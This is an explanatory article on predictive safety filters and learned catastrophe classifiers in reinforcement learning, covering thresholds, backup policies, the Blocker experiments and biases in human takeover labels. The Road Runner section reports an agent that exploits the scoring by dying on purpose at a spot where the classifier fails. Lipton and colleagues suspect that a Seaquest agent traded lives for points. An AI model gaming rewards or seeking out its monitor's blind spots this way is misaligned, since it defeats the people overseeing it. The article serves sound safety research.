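# Predictive safety filters and learned catastrophe classifiers in reinforcement learning

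## What a safety filter does and how it can fail

A safety filter checks each action an autonomous system proposes before the system carries it out. It predicts whether the action would lead to a state where serious harm is unavoidable and, if so, substitutes a safer one. Much of the interest in these filters comes from machine learning, because a controller that has learned its behaviour from data can perform well for a long time and then fail in unfamiliar conditions. Borquez and Fisac (2026) observe in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* that such a controller outputs a failing action in the same way as any other, so its output gives no sign of the failure.

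Many of these controllers come from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. At each step, the learning program, or agent, receives a description of its situation (the state), chooses an action, and gets a reward, a number that scores the step. For a car, the state might be its position and speed, the actions might be braking and accelerating, and the reward might be the distance covered. A policy is the rule that picks an action for each state, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward over time. The agent's own policy, which a filter supervises, is called the task policy.

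A reinforcement learning agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings has no reason to avoid a disastrous action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and received the bad reward. This is a problem where even one disaster is unacceptable, and Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) based their case for having a human block actions on it in *Trial without Error*. A larger penalty does not prevent the first disaster, because the agent receives it only afterwards. Training in a simulator makes disasters harmless, but what the agent learns carries over only if the simulator is faithful, and Saunders and colleagues thought it infeasible to simulate people accurately for many tasks. Copying a human demonstrator gives a much safer start, though later reinforcement learning can introduce dangerous behaviour again.

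Most learning algorithms with proven performance guarantees rely on trying every kind of behaviour, and the proofs assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, dropped that assumption. They gave each step a probability of avoiding catastrophe and scored the agent by the product of those probabilities, so a 99.9 percent chance at each step leaves a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand steps. They proved that, in general, an algorithm either consults a mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that ordinary methods can learn, however, the agent can avoid catastrophe while asking for help less and less often. In both cases, knowledge of what is dangerous has to come from something other than the agent's own accidents,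 and a safety filter is one way to supply it.

### Monitor, backup policy and intervention rule

Control engineers developed many kinds of safety filter under different names. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews them and shows that they share one structure. A monitor scores each proposed action, and a backup policy, whose only objective is safety, can take over. An intervention rule connects the monitor to the backup policy. The backup policy can be as simple as braking to a standstill. If it is trained, it is called a recovery policy.

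*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most common rule. Let *a* be the action that the task policy proposes in state *s*, Δ(*s*, *a*) the monitor's estimate of the safety margin, and *m* a threshold. The system executes *a* if Δ(*s*, *a*) > *m*, and the backup action otherwise.

Switching of this kind is simple, but it can produce jerky motion when the task policy keeps steering towards the boundary and the filter keeps steering away. It also deprives the agent of feedback on its proposed actions, because the executed action no longer depends on them. Alternatively, the filter can correct the proposed action by searching for the closest one that passes the check. Cao and colleagues instead execute a weighted average of the proposed and backup actions, with more weight on the backup as risk rises.

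Monitors differ mostly in where the score comes from. It can come from a classifier trained on human decisions to block, a safety critic (a learned function that predicts how likely or how close failure is), a search for a safe escape using a model of the system, or a forecast from a learned world model.

Whatever its source, the score has to settle a particular question: after this action, could the backup policy still keep the system out of harm from then on? If the filter accepts only actions for which the answer is yes, then the backup is still available at the next step, and at the step after that. Hsu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem with three conditions:

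- The monitor approves an action only if the backup really could keep the system safe afterwards, under every disturbance within the assumed limits.
- The intervention rule never lets a failing action through while the backup's own action passes.
- The system starts in a state where the backup's action passes.

Under these conditions the system stays safe whatever the task policy proposes, so a half-trained policy gets the same protection as a good one. The filter may never use the backup; it only keeps the option open. The monitor is the weak spot, because a neural network trained to score actions meets the monitor's condition approximately at best. Hsu and colleagues warn that filters with learned critics come with no guarantee of their own.

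### The point of no return

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 10 metres per second, on a road too narrow to swerve, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour* (2017) derives the stopping distance by setting the car's kinetic energy equal to the work done by the brakes. The result is speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 10 metres for this car. At 9 metres from the wall, the car hasn't hit anything, but even if it brakes as hard as it can, it will hit the wall about 1.4 seconds later at 3.2 metres per second.

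The failure set contains the harmful states themselves, here contact with the wall. The unsafe set contains all states from which no available action can avoid the failure set, here every combination of speed and distance that leaves too little room to stop. All other states make up the maximal safe set. When outcomes are partly random, a run that starts outside the maximal safe set may stay safe by luck, but *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no fixed rule for choosing actions from the current state can keep it safe forever with probability 1.

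Because a filter judges actions, it has to intervene before the car crosses the boundary. Suppose it decides ten times a second. At 10.5 metres the car is still safe, since braking at once would leave half a metre to spare. Holding speed for another tenth of a second would take it to 9.5 metres, too close to stop in time. Holding speed is therefore an unsafe action in a safe state, and this is the last decision at which refusing it can keep the car safe. If the brakes respond half a second after the command, the car covers another 5 metres first, so the boundary lies at 15 metres and the filter has to intervene earlier.

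The distance between the boundary and the harm varies greatly. At 1 metre per second, the same car stops in 10 centimetres, and someone who looks up just before contact can still prevent the crash. At 10 metres per second on ice, where braking slows the car by only 0.5 metres per second each second, it needs 100 metres to stop. The decisive mistake then happens ten seconds' drive from the wall, when the view ahead may be mostly empty road.

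Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if changing course just beforehand would prevent it. In their example, the video game Pong, a paddle about to enter a forbidden zone can still move away, but a lost point often results from an error hundreds of frames earlier. They tested only locally avoidable catastrophes, so their human overseers needed no skill at the games. Success in such a test is weak evidence that a filter would work when it must predict catastrophes ten seconds ahead.

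If the unsafe set were known exactly, a filter could block every action that leads into it and allow all others. Hsu and colleagues show that such a filter would not reduce performance, because the task policy could still reach the best result compatible with safety. But the filter is hard to compute, because the standard numerical method uses a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues' 2023 review put the method's limit at about six variables.

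Many practical filters therefore use a smaller region where the backup can be shown to work, and block even harmless actions that would leave it. In the extreme case, a filter prevents collisions by never letting the robot move. Some early self-driving prototypes were nearly this cautious, and took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

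A miss, or false negative, is an unsafe action that the filter accepts. A false alarm, or false positive, is a safe action that it refuses. The miss rate is the share of unsafe actions that the filter accepts, and the refusal rate is the share of safe actions that it refuses. Conservatism is the filter's tendency to refuse safe actions, together with the resulting loss of task performance.

Suppose the car's filter has an imperfect distance sensor. The table shows, for seven invented moments on the road, how much room would actually be left if the car drove on for one more step and then braked to a stop (a negative number means a collision), and the filter's estimate of that room. The filter blocks the car from driving on when the estimate is below the threshold.

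| Room truly left | Estimate | Threshold 0 m | Threshold 1 m | Threshold 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 m | −1.0 m | refused | refused | refused |
| −0.5 m | 0.6 m | miss | refused | refused |
| −0.2 m | 1.4 m | miss | miss | refused |
| 0.8 m | −0.3 m | false alarm | false alarm | false alarm |
| 1.5 m | 0.7 m | accepted | false alarm | false alarm |
| 2.5 m | 1.8 m | accepted | accepted | false alarm |
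| 4.0 m | 3.5 m | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| **Total** | | 2 misses, 1 false alarm | 1 miss, 2 false alarms | 0 misses, 3 false alarms |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 2 metres lowers the miss rate from two in three to zero but raises the refusal rate from one in four to three in four. No threshold brings both to zero, because some safe actions have lower estimates than some unsafe ones. That would require a better estimate. Many monitors score danger instead of remaining room, so for them a lower threshold is stricter. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold on such a score, accepting many false alarms, and then raising it until the agent can learn its task.

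In real driving, nobody has the data in the first column. When a filter brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been needless, or it may have prevented a crash. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that an alarm isn't false just because the failure was prevented, and that counting false alarms takes independent evidence of whether a failure was coming. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) uses a cruder measure that doesn't need this evidence. It compares filters by their "filter-inactive set", the states in which a filter leaves the proposed action unchanged. A larger set means less interference, but the measure doesn't show whether the interference was justified.

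Simulation can fill in the column missing from the table above. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) simulated a car on a race track. The car's state has only five variables, so they could compute the maximal safe set numerically and score several monitors against it. They counted misclassified states, whereas the table counts actions. They stress that a miss can directly compromise safety, while a false alarm only reduces performance.

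Their results also show that an error rate averaged over all states is a poor guide to crashes unless we also know which states the task policy visits and how the filter uses the monitor's score. One monitor, a neural network, had a miss rate of zero and a false-alarm rate of 37 percent. With this monitor, the car never collided and got further round the track than with any other, including the exact safe set. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network was precise in the states that mattered for the task and poor elsewhere. Another monitor, which scores a state by the outcome of a backup manoeuvre, had a miss rate of only 2.35 percent and a false-alarm rate of 7 percent, but just 73 of its 100 runs were free of collisions. Wang and colleagues think the likely cause is a smoothing step they used to turn the score into a workable filter.

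A stricter threshold need not reduce performance much. On a more realistic car model, one filter kept 98 percent of runs free of collisions while the car passed 125.5 track markers on average. Requiring a small extra margin raised the collision-free share to 100 percent and lowered the average to 124.9 markers, though a difference of two runs in a hundred is weak evidence that safety improved.

### Forecast, threshold and backup

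To prevent a catastrophe, a filter needs a correct forecast, a suitable threshold and a backup policy that works, all at the same moment.

Forecasts are most likely to go wrong in conditions that nobody prepared for. A learned monitor still produces a score when a situation is out of distribution, meaning unlike its training data, and that score may look normal. Filters based on equations have a similar weakness, since their guarantees hold only in the operational design domain, the set of conditions their designers assumed. If rain cuts the car's braking from 5 to 4 metres per second every second, the car needs 12.5 metres to stop, but a filter that assumes a dry road lets it hold its speed until it is too close to stop in time.

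A cautious threshold can compensate for some of this error. Borquez and Fisac tested the idea on a simulated racing car. Its task policy had trained on gentle left-hand bends, so the test track's sharp corners and right turns were out of distribution, and without a filter the car crashed in 45 of 60 laps. They added a filter that limits how much of its remaining clearance the car may use in one step, with a permissive setting of 55 percent and a cautious one of 8 percent. When tyre grip matched the filter's assumption, neither setting led to a crash in 60 laps, and the cautious setting added about one second to a 30-second lap.

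Next they cut the friction coefficient from 1.05 to 0.6 without changing the filter. The permissive setting now led to crashes in 10 of 60 laps, while the cautious setting led to none. The experiment covers only three tracks and one reduced friction value, so it doesn't show how large an error in friction the cautious setting could tolerate.

A filter that correctly rejects an action must still replace it with a safe one. Stopping works for a car on an open road, but Gao and colleagues point out that a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall, and that cutting the power to a machine may make it drop its load. The replacement must also start early enough. The interval between the alarm and the failure, which Gao and colleagues call the lead time, must be long enough to switch control and complete the manoeuvre. If the alarm comes half a second before impact, the car is 5 metres from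 the wall and still hits it at 7 metres per second with the brakes fully on.

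## Classifiers that learn to recognise catastrophic actions

A person watching an agent can often tell that an action is about to end badly, even if they can't write down a rule for it. One family of filters tries to reproduce this judgement. A person blocks dangerous actions for a while, and a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, learns to make the same decisions.

### Action pruning

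The idea grew out of action pruning, which Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) described in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. They put a program between the agent and its environment. The program can change the actions that reach the environment and the states and rewards that reach the agent, and it needs no knowledge of how the agent learns.

One example is a grid with lava pits. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the human blocks the move. The agent stays where it is and receives a reward of −200 or lower, with no sign that a person intervened. The program stores the blocked state-action pair in a table and blocks it automatically from then on. Once the table holds every catastrophic pair, the human can stop watching.

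The human's knowledge can be approximate. Let *Q\**(*s*, *a*) be the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards, and let *Q*<sub>H</sub>(*s*, *a*) be the human's estimate of it, never wrong by more than β. The program keeps an action only if

*Q*<sub>H</sub>(*s*, *a*) ≥ max<sub>*a′*</sub> *Q*<sub>H</sub>(*s*, *a′*) − 2β.

Pruning never removes the best action, because its estimate is at most β too low and any other action's is at most β too high. A remaining action can be at most 4β worse than the best one, when its estimate is β too high and the best action's is β too low. If the estimates are accurate to within 10 points, pruning removes every action more than 40 points worse than the best one, including a step into lava that is 200 points worse. The bound applies to each action separately, so small losses can still add up over a run.

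Abel and colleagues tried pruning in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, where they defined moving the paddle too fast as a catastrophe. Over 400,000 actions, an agent without pruning did about five times worse in total reward, although by the end it was performing nearly as well. A program checked the paddle's speed and no human took part, so the experiment didn't test whether a person or a classifier could recognise a catastrophe.

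A table also works only where the same states recur, and camera images almost never repeat exactly. For such cases, Abel and colleagues proposed replacing the table with a classifier trained on the human's decisions. The main difficulty they foresaw was that the classifier has to recognise every catastrophe while the mix of situations it meets keeps changing as the agent learns.

### Training the Blocker

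Saunders and colleagues, who included two of the pruning paper's authors, built such a classifier later in 2017 and called it the Blocker. Their scheme has three stages:

1. **Human oversight, about 4.5 hours.** A new agent starts to learn a video game, which runs slowly enough for a person to keep up. The person sees each state and proposed action. If the action is catastrophic, the person sends a safe one to the game instead, and the agent gets a penalty in place of its reward.
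2. **Blocker training.** With the game paused, a neural network trains on the recorded states and actions, each labelled as blocked or allowed. It learns to output a danger score between 0 and 1. The researchers set a low blocking threshold to avoid misses.
3. **Blocker oversight, 12 to 24 hours.** The Blocker takes the person's place and the game runs at full speed. The Blocker stays on for good, even after the agent has mastered the game.

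The filter also needs a backup policy, which here was a simple rule for each game. In Pong, the filter replaced a blocked action with "up". In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again, and the filter always allowed the action with the lowest danger score so that the agent had a move, even if every available action was deadly. These crude rules had a chance of working because the chosen catastrophes were all locally avoidable.

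### Three Atari games

Losing an Atari game harms no one, so Saunders and colleagues chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophes and counted them. Two of the researchers oversaw the agents.

| Game | Outcome declared catastrophic | No oversight | With the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Space Invaders | Agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Over 10,000 catastrophes | None |
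| Road Runner | Agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.005 deaths per frame | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Blocking didn't seem to make the games harder to learn. The blocked agents improved faster than agents that received penalties but no blocks.

The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had never supervised. One of them had previously trained on a version of the game that rewarded it for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker still stopped every attempt. This was a demanding test of whether the Blocker could handle a change in the agent's behaviour, but the catastrophe itself was easy to recognise because it depends on little more than the paddle's height.

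In Space Invaders, the agent starts at the left of the screen. After the human had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, so it produced no examples of shots at the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for those examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right instead. This remedy requires knowing in advance where the catastrophes are.

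### The Road Runner exploit

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that collects birdseed while a coyote chases it. Running away is enough to survive Level 1. But an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more points than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Reinforcement learning agents had already discovered this "score exploit" in earlier research. The exploit gave the task policy an incentive to cause the outcome that the filter was supposed to prevent.

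An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of the exploit, and deaths stayed rare for most of training, apart from a few spikes. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that this was because the agent was moving along the very top of the screen to the top right corner, where it waited for the coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker missed these deaths because the bird looks different at the top of the screen.

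Random exploration produced an unusual death that the Blocker failed to prevent, and the extra points reinforced the behaviour. Trial and error had thus become a search for the classifier's mistakes, even though the agent did not need to know that a Blocker existed. Preliminary runs had already exposed different mistakes in an even earlier Blocker. Testing on held-out examples from the oversight phase could hardly have revealed the problem, because a miss rate depends on which actions the policy proposes, and the agent adopted this behaviour only millions of frames later.

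Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the Blocker. Average deaths fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. With the uncorrected labels, the Blocker had cut deaths only 2.5-fold from an unsupervised agent's 0.005 per frame, so faulty labels accounted for much of its early failure.

Even so, one death per 10,000 frames would mean about 1,600 deaths over another 16 million frames, and the agent might find another exploit in a longer run. Saunders and colleagues published a 2018 conference abstract that covers Pong and Space Invaders but omits Road Runner, so people who read only that version get a more favourable impression of the results.

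### Why penalties alone did not work

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that went through the same human oversight but were afterwards only penalised for catastrophes. The penalty exceeded the best achievable score by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. (In Space Invaders the learning algorithm capped every reward and penalty at one point, which makes the comparison there less informative.) The penalised agents' catastrophes became rare but never stopped, although one would expect them to stop after a few bad experiences.

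The explanation is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. An agent that avoids a catastrophe stops collecting examples of it. Its recent experience then consists of safe play, so its aversion fades and it eventually tries the dangerous action again.

Random choice was another possible cause, since the Pong agent picks its actions at random, favouring those it rates highly. To separate the two causes, Saunders and colleagues switched off the randomness, the learning, or both in an agent supervised by the Blocker, and counted the catastrophic actions it proposed per episode.

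| How the agent chooses | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| By chance | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always its top-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing only the randomness raised the rate of catastrophes. Stopping only the learning cut the rate to a quarter, and doing both brought it to zero. While the agent kept learning, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and three in ten, long after it had mastered the game. These swings are strong evidence of forgetting for this agent and this game. The Blocker doesn't have this problem because its training ends before it takes over.

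Penalised agents also keep having accidents in newer experiments. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that lost a point for slipping into lava learned to collect a reasonable reward but kept slipping throughout training, while agents with a safety filter had few accidents. The penalty was only as large as the reward for reaching the goal, so the accidents may not be due to forgetting.

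### Intrinsic fear

A classifier can also counter forgetting as part of the learning process. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first circulated in 2016) describes one such classifier, the "fear model". It is a second neural network that estimates the probability *F*(*s*) that state *s* will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius.

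Its examples come from catastrophes that the agent has already suffered. Each time one happens, the last few states before it go into a danger store, and the earlier states of that run go into a safe store. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both. Since catastrophes are rare, the danger store can keep all of them, however long ago they happened. The agent then learns to value an action at

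*y* = *r* + max<sub>*a′*</sub> *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − λ*F*(*s′*),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* the next state, *Q* the agent's own estimate of future reward, and λ the "fear factor", which sets the size of the penalty. Nothing blocks the action, so this is a way of shaping the task policy and not a safety filter.

Lipton and colleagues designed a small game to provoke forgetting. A player on a hillside earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it climbs too far. An ordinary agent soon learned to stay safe, but later began always climbing. With intrinsic fear, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs. In the larger games Asteroids and Seaquest, the method raised the score, but it reduced deaths only in Asteroids and left the death rate in Seaquest, a submarine game, about the same. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the Seaquest agent was trading lives for points, which a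 reliable block would prevent but a penalty allows.

The fear radius must be large enough for the fear model to warn the agent while it can still avoid failure. Lipton and colleagues first used a short radius in a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart. In the bad runs, the model gave warning only in the five moves before a failure, when the agent could no longer correct its course. They then increased the radius to 20.

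They also proved that if the fear model is accurate and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most λε in average reward, where ε is the probability that the best policy is in a danger state. For the hillside game they set λ to 40. With that setting, the guarantee is useless once ε reaches 2.5 percent, because the permitted loss is then as large as the highest possible reward.

### What the labels cost

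A Blocker that learns from human interventions can avoid the first catastrophe, but only if a person watches until there are enough examples. Saunders and colleagues estimated the time with a simple formula:

*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*

Here *t* is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and *N* is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120. The product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

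ρ was low because the agent was a beginner at Pong and constantly steered into the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. Training examples for the filter take longer to collect from a safer agent. If the human had started with an agent that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break.

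Catastrophes that appear only late in a task also increase the human time required. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms where the player can fall from ledges, an agent at the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. A person would need at least a year to watch them all.

The Blocker saved labour where it worked. Saunders and colleagues labelled about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in 4 hours, while the agent trained on 5 million. They estimated that supervising the whole run would take 125 hours. Labelling 5 million frames at the same rate would take about 500 hours, and their estimate may be lower because the agent chose an action only on every fourth frame.

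To reduce the human labour further, they suggested agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a human is there to block them, and algorithms that call the human only near danger or in unfamiliar situations. These algorithms must not miss a novel catastrophe, because no human would be watching to block it.

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to make better use of each label by collecting the training data from an agent that plans with a learned model of its surroundings. They expected this agent to provide a better mix of examples than an ordinary learner. In a small grid world surrounded by water, with 1,000 labelled steps, 81 percent of the resulting Blocker's refusals were correct, compared with 70 percent for a Blocker trained on an ordinary agent's data.

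Prakash and colleagues also report that their Blocker caught more of the unsafe actions on average than the ordinary one, but their figures contradict this. Across four sizes of training set, their Blocker caught an average of 98 percent and the ordinary one 98.5 percent, though theirs raised fewer false alarms.

Both of their Blockers trained on 1,000 steps caught at least 96 percent of unsafe actions in held-out data. But an ordinary agent trained under a Blocker of this kind still had 157 catastrophes, compared with 188 without one. The planning agent had 22 catastrophes with a Blocker and 100 without. As on Wang and colleagues' race track, a low miss rate didn't guarantee few catastrophes.

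### Looking further ahead

These Blockers all assess only the current state and action, which suits locally avoidable catastrophes. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) got earlier warnings by adding a dynamics model, a network that learns to predict the next state from the current state and action.

Before each action, the system simulates several steps of the agent's current policy in four such models. Four Blockers score each simulated step, and the system averages their scores. If the highest average along the path exceeds the threshold, a planner uses the same models to search for a safer action. The human labels only the failure set, which is contact with an obstacle, and the system uses the simulations to identify the unsafe set, which is the earlier actions that lead to contact.

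PuckWorld, one of Xu and colleagues' test tasks, shows why the number of steps they look ahead matters. A puck moves at up to 0.025 units per step, and each step of braking reduces its speed by at most 0.002. By the stopping-distance formula, it needs about 0.16 units to stop from full speed. They looked ten steps ahead, which covers 0.25 units. Five steps would have covered only 0.125, so the alarm would have come too late. In a second version of the task, the puck can stop within one step, so they looked only one step ahead.

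They compared their system with a version of the 2017 scheme that used the same Blocker and planner. Both handled the puck that stops at once. With the sluggish puck, and in three tasks with a robot arm or a four-legged walker, the 2017 scheme failed to prevent catastrophes effectively. The new system had almost no catastrophes in PuckWorld and far fewer than the 2017 scheme in the other tasks. Its graded penalty and different exploration method may explain some of the improvement, but the contrast between the two pucks suggests that much of it came from the look-ahead.

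The system used surprisingly permissive thresholds, intervening only when the predicted probability of catastrophe reached 0.96 or 0.99, depending on the task. It relied on looking ahead for caution, whereas Saunders and colleagues had relied on a low threshold.

Xu and colleagues kept labelling to three to five hours per task by hiding the collision penalty from the agent, so that it wouldn't learn to avoid obstacles, and by starting some episodes close to an obstacle. They had to set the number of steps by hand for each task, which requires some knowledge of how early the danger begins. Their system checks whether the current policy would crash, but not whether the planner could still prevent it, so with too few steps it can predict a crash correctly but too late to stop it.

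### What later work kept

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents action pruning, which uses masks to remove unsafe actions, as a standard tool. Leaving the filter on permanently also remains common, partly because an agent trained with a filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns of this risk, which the Atari experiments didn't examine.

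Researchers have largely given up on eliminating human oversight. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders conceded that handing oversight over completely to the system may be impossible in many domains, because an agent can reach new kinds of situation late in training. Either a person must keep watching, or the system must detect new situations and call a person back.

In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) trained a robot's failure classifier on the moments just before a human intervened. A learned dynamics model predicts possible futures for the classifier to score. If the system predicts a failure, it alerts a person, and any new interventions become training data for the next round. After three rounds, the robot, with human help, succeeded in 92.5 percent of attempts at one physical task and 82.9 percent at another.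 The best competing method reached 57.5 and 70 percent with a similar number of interventions.

Recent systems also still combine recognition with look-ahead. *ReAP* (2026) pairs a detector for failures already visible with a predictor of what a proposed action will cause, and raises an alarm if either component does. On three real robot tasks, it matched or beat six other monitors in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching failures and to passing normal behaviour, but its scores of 0.71 to 0.90 still leave many errors. *RoboMonitor* (2026) caught 15 of 18 failures on a physical packing task without triggering any needless recoveries. Missing three failures in 18 may be acceptable when the result is a badly packed reel, but Saunders and colleagues aimed to miss none.

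Other researchers have changed what they ask of the human. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) consider constant oversight infeasible. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, a person plays for a few minutes inside a learned simulator, where crashes are harmless, then compares short clips and says which behaviour was unsafe. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) instead has the agent defer to a mentor, who needs to know one safe action but not recognise every catastrophic one.

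## Delay, inconsistency and bias in human intervention labels

The Atari overseers could judge each proposed action before the game carried it out. A moving robot or car can't wait for approval, so the person watches it and takes over after noticing that something is going wrong. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, consider it unrealistic for a robot to check every action with a human first, so the person has to decide whether to intervene without seeing what the robot is about to do.

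A classifier trained on takeovers therefore learns from the person's reaction time, caution and attention as well as from the danger.

### A label eight steps late

A car approaches a wall at 10 metres per second and makes ten decisions a second. To stop in time, it has to brake 10.5 metres from the wall, but it holds its speed. If the overseer needs 0.8 seconds to react, the takeover comes eight steps later, 2.5 metres from the wall, and the car hits it at 8.7 metres per second even with the brakes fully on. In the recording, all eight unsafe actions between 10.5 and 3.5 metres count as allowed. A classifier trained on many such recordings would learn to intervene at 2.5 metres.

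The simplest remedy is to shift the start of the danger label eight steps back, to 10.5 metres. This works only if the delay is always the same. If the overseer had reacted in 0.5 seconds, the shifted label would start at 13.5 metres and mark three safe actions as dangerous, so the filter would learn to raise false alarms. If the overseer had taken one second, the label would start at 8.5 metres and leave two unsafe actions marked as safe, so the filter would learn to let unsafe actions through.

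A late takeover is also less likely to prevent the accident. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) tested this in a driving simulator, in situations where a safe way out still existed at the normal moment of takeover. Delaying the expert by 0.3 seconds, which is three steps for the car described above, raised the collision rate from 11.1 to 28.0 percent. Taking over earlier than normal brought no clear benefit.

### What prompts a takeover

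Reaction time is only part of the delay. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) noticed in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that their overseers sometimes saw a simulated car slowly making a mistake and waited to see whether it would recover. Overseers also can't see some errors until they have added up.

The best measurements of what makes people intervene come from *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026). Eight people familiar with remote control of robots each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers had already trained a near-optimal policy for each task, so they could calculate how good every action was.

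The robot's actions were about equally good, relative to the best available action, whether or not the person was intervening. Takeovers tended instead to follow a lack of progress over the preceding steps. On held-out data, a rule based on single bad actions found 45 percent of takeovers, and 11 percent of its predictions were correct. A rule based on stalled progress found 61 percent, and 17.5 percent of its predictions were correct. Random guessing at the rate people intervened scored 8 percent on both measures. Most of the better rule's predictions were still wrong, so much of what makes a person step in remains unexplained.

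These tasks involved no catastrophes, and participants were supposed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so it isn't surprising that stalls prompted takeovers. People guarding against a crash may behave differently. But the result shows that people can take over because the robot is slow as easily as because it is in danger. A classifier that treats every takeover as a sign of danger would learn to block harmless actions. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend recording each takeover's trigger and purpose, along with the actions the robot proposed and carried out, so that engineers can separate protective withdrawals from help with the task.

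A person may also take over when the robot's action is no worse than their own. The human's action was better in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections, depending on the participant. In 30 percent of takeovers, the person moved the robot further from its goal. The reference policy may undervalue a sensible but different way of doing the task, though that is unlikely to explain all of these cases.

People also differ in how long they wait before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices reported relying on clear signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped moving. Experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover on its own, and one of them thought afterwards that waiting even longer might have made the intervention unnecessary. So two competent people can label the same robot behaviour differently. The evidence comes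 from participants' explanations after each scenario, which describe these differences but do not measure them.

### Trust, effort and silence

Most of the time the overseer does nothing, and a classifier has to learn from that too. Korkmaz and Bıyık offer a formula for when a person steps in:

*P*(takeover) = Φ(*Q*<sub>own</sub> − *Q*<sub>expected</sub> − *c*)

*Q*<sub>own</sub> is the value of the action the person would take, *Q*<sub>expected</sub> is the value of the action the person expects the robot to take, and *c* is the effort of stepping in. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts the result into a probability, mapping zero to 50 percent.

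Suppose a robot is moving towards a glass jar. The person's own action would be worth 10 points, the person expects the robot's action to be worth 7, and the effort of taking over is 1. The probability of a takeover is then Φ(2), or 98 percent. If someone who trusts the robot more expects its action to be worth 9.5, the probability drops to Φ(−0.5), or 31 percent. The robot's actual action does not appear in the formula, so these probabilities are the same whether it is about to stop or about to smash the jar.

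Korkmaz and Bıyık interpret a lack of intervention as a sign that the robot's behaviour was good enough. By their own formula, a person could equally fail to intervene because they trust the robot too much or find the controls awkward. The formula also assumes that the person is watching. If they are looking elsewhere, the lack of intervention is not evidence about safety either way.

An overseer who trusts the robot more intervenes less often, even if the robot has not improved. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against treating fewer interventions as progress when failures are rising. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier system, Sirius, that treats takeovers as evidence of how much the human trusts the robot and weights the recorded steps differently in training.

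A learning system can also estimate the person's expectations as a hidden quantity. Korkmaz and Bıyık train two neural networks together on the times when the person took over and the times when they did not. One network becomes the robot's new policy, and the other predicts what the person believed the robot would do. They set the effort *c* by hand. Some such choice is hard to avoid because only the sum of *Q*<sub>expected</sub> and *c* affects the probability, so raising trust by one point and lowering effort by one point changes nothing. Their method matched or beat competing methods in four simulated tasks, but the simulated overseers followed the formula the method assumes, which real people may not.

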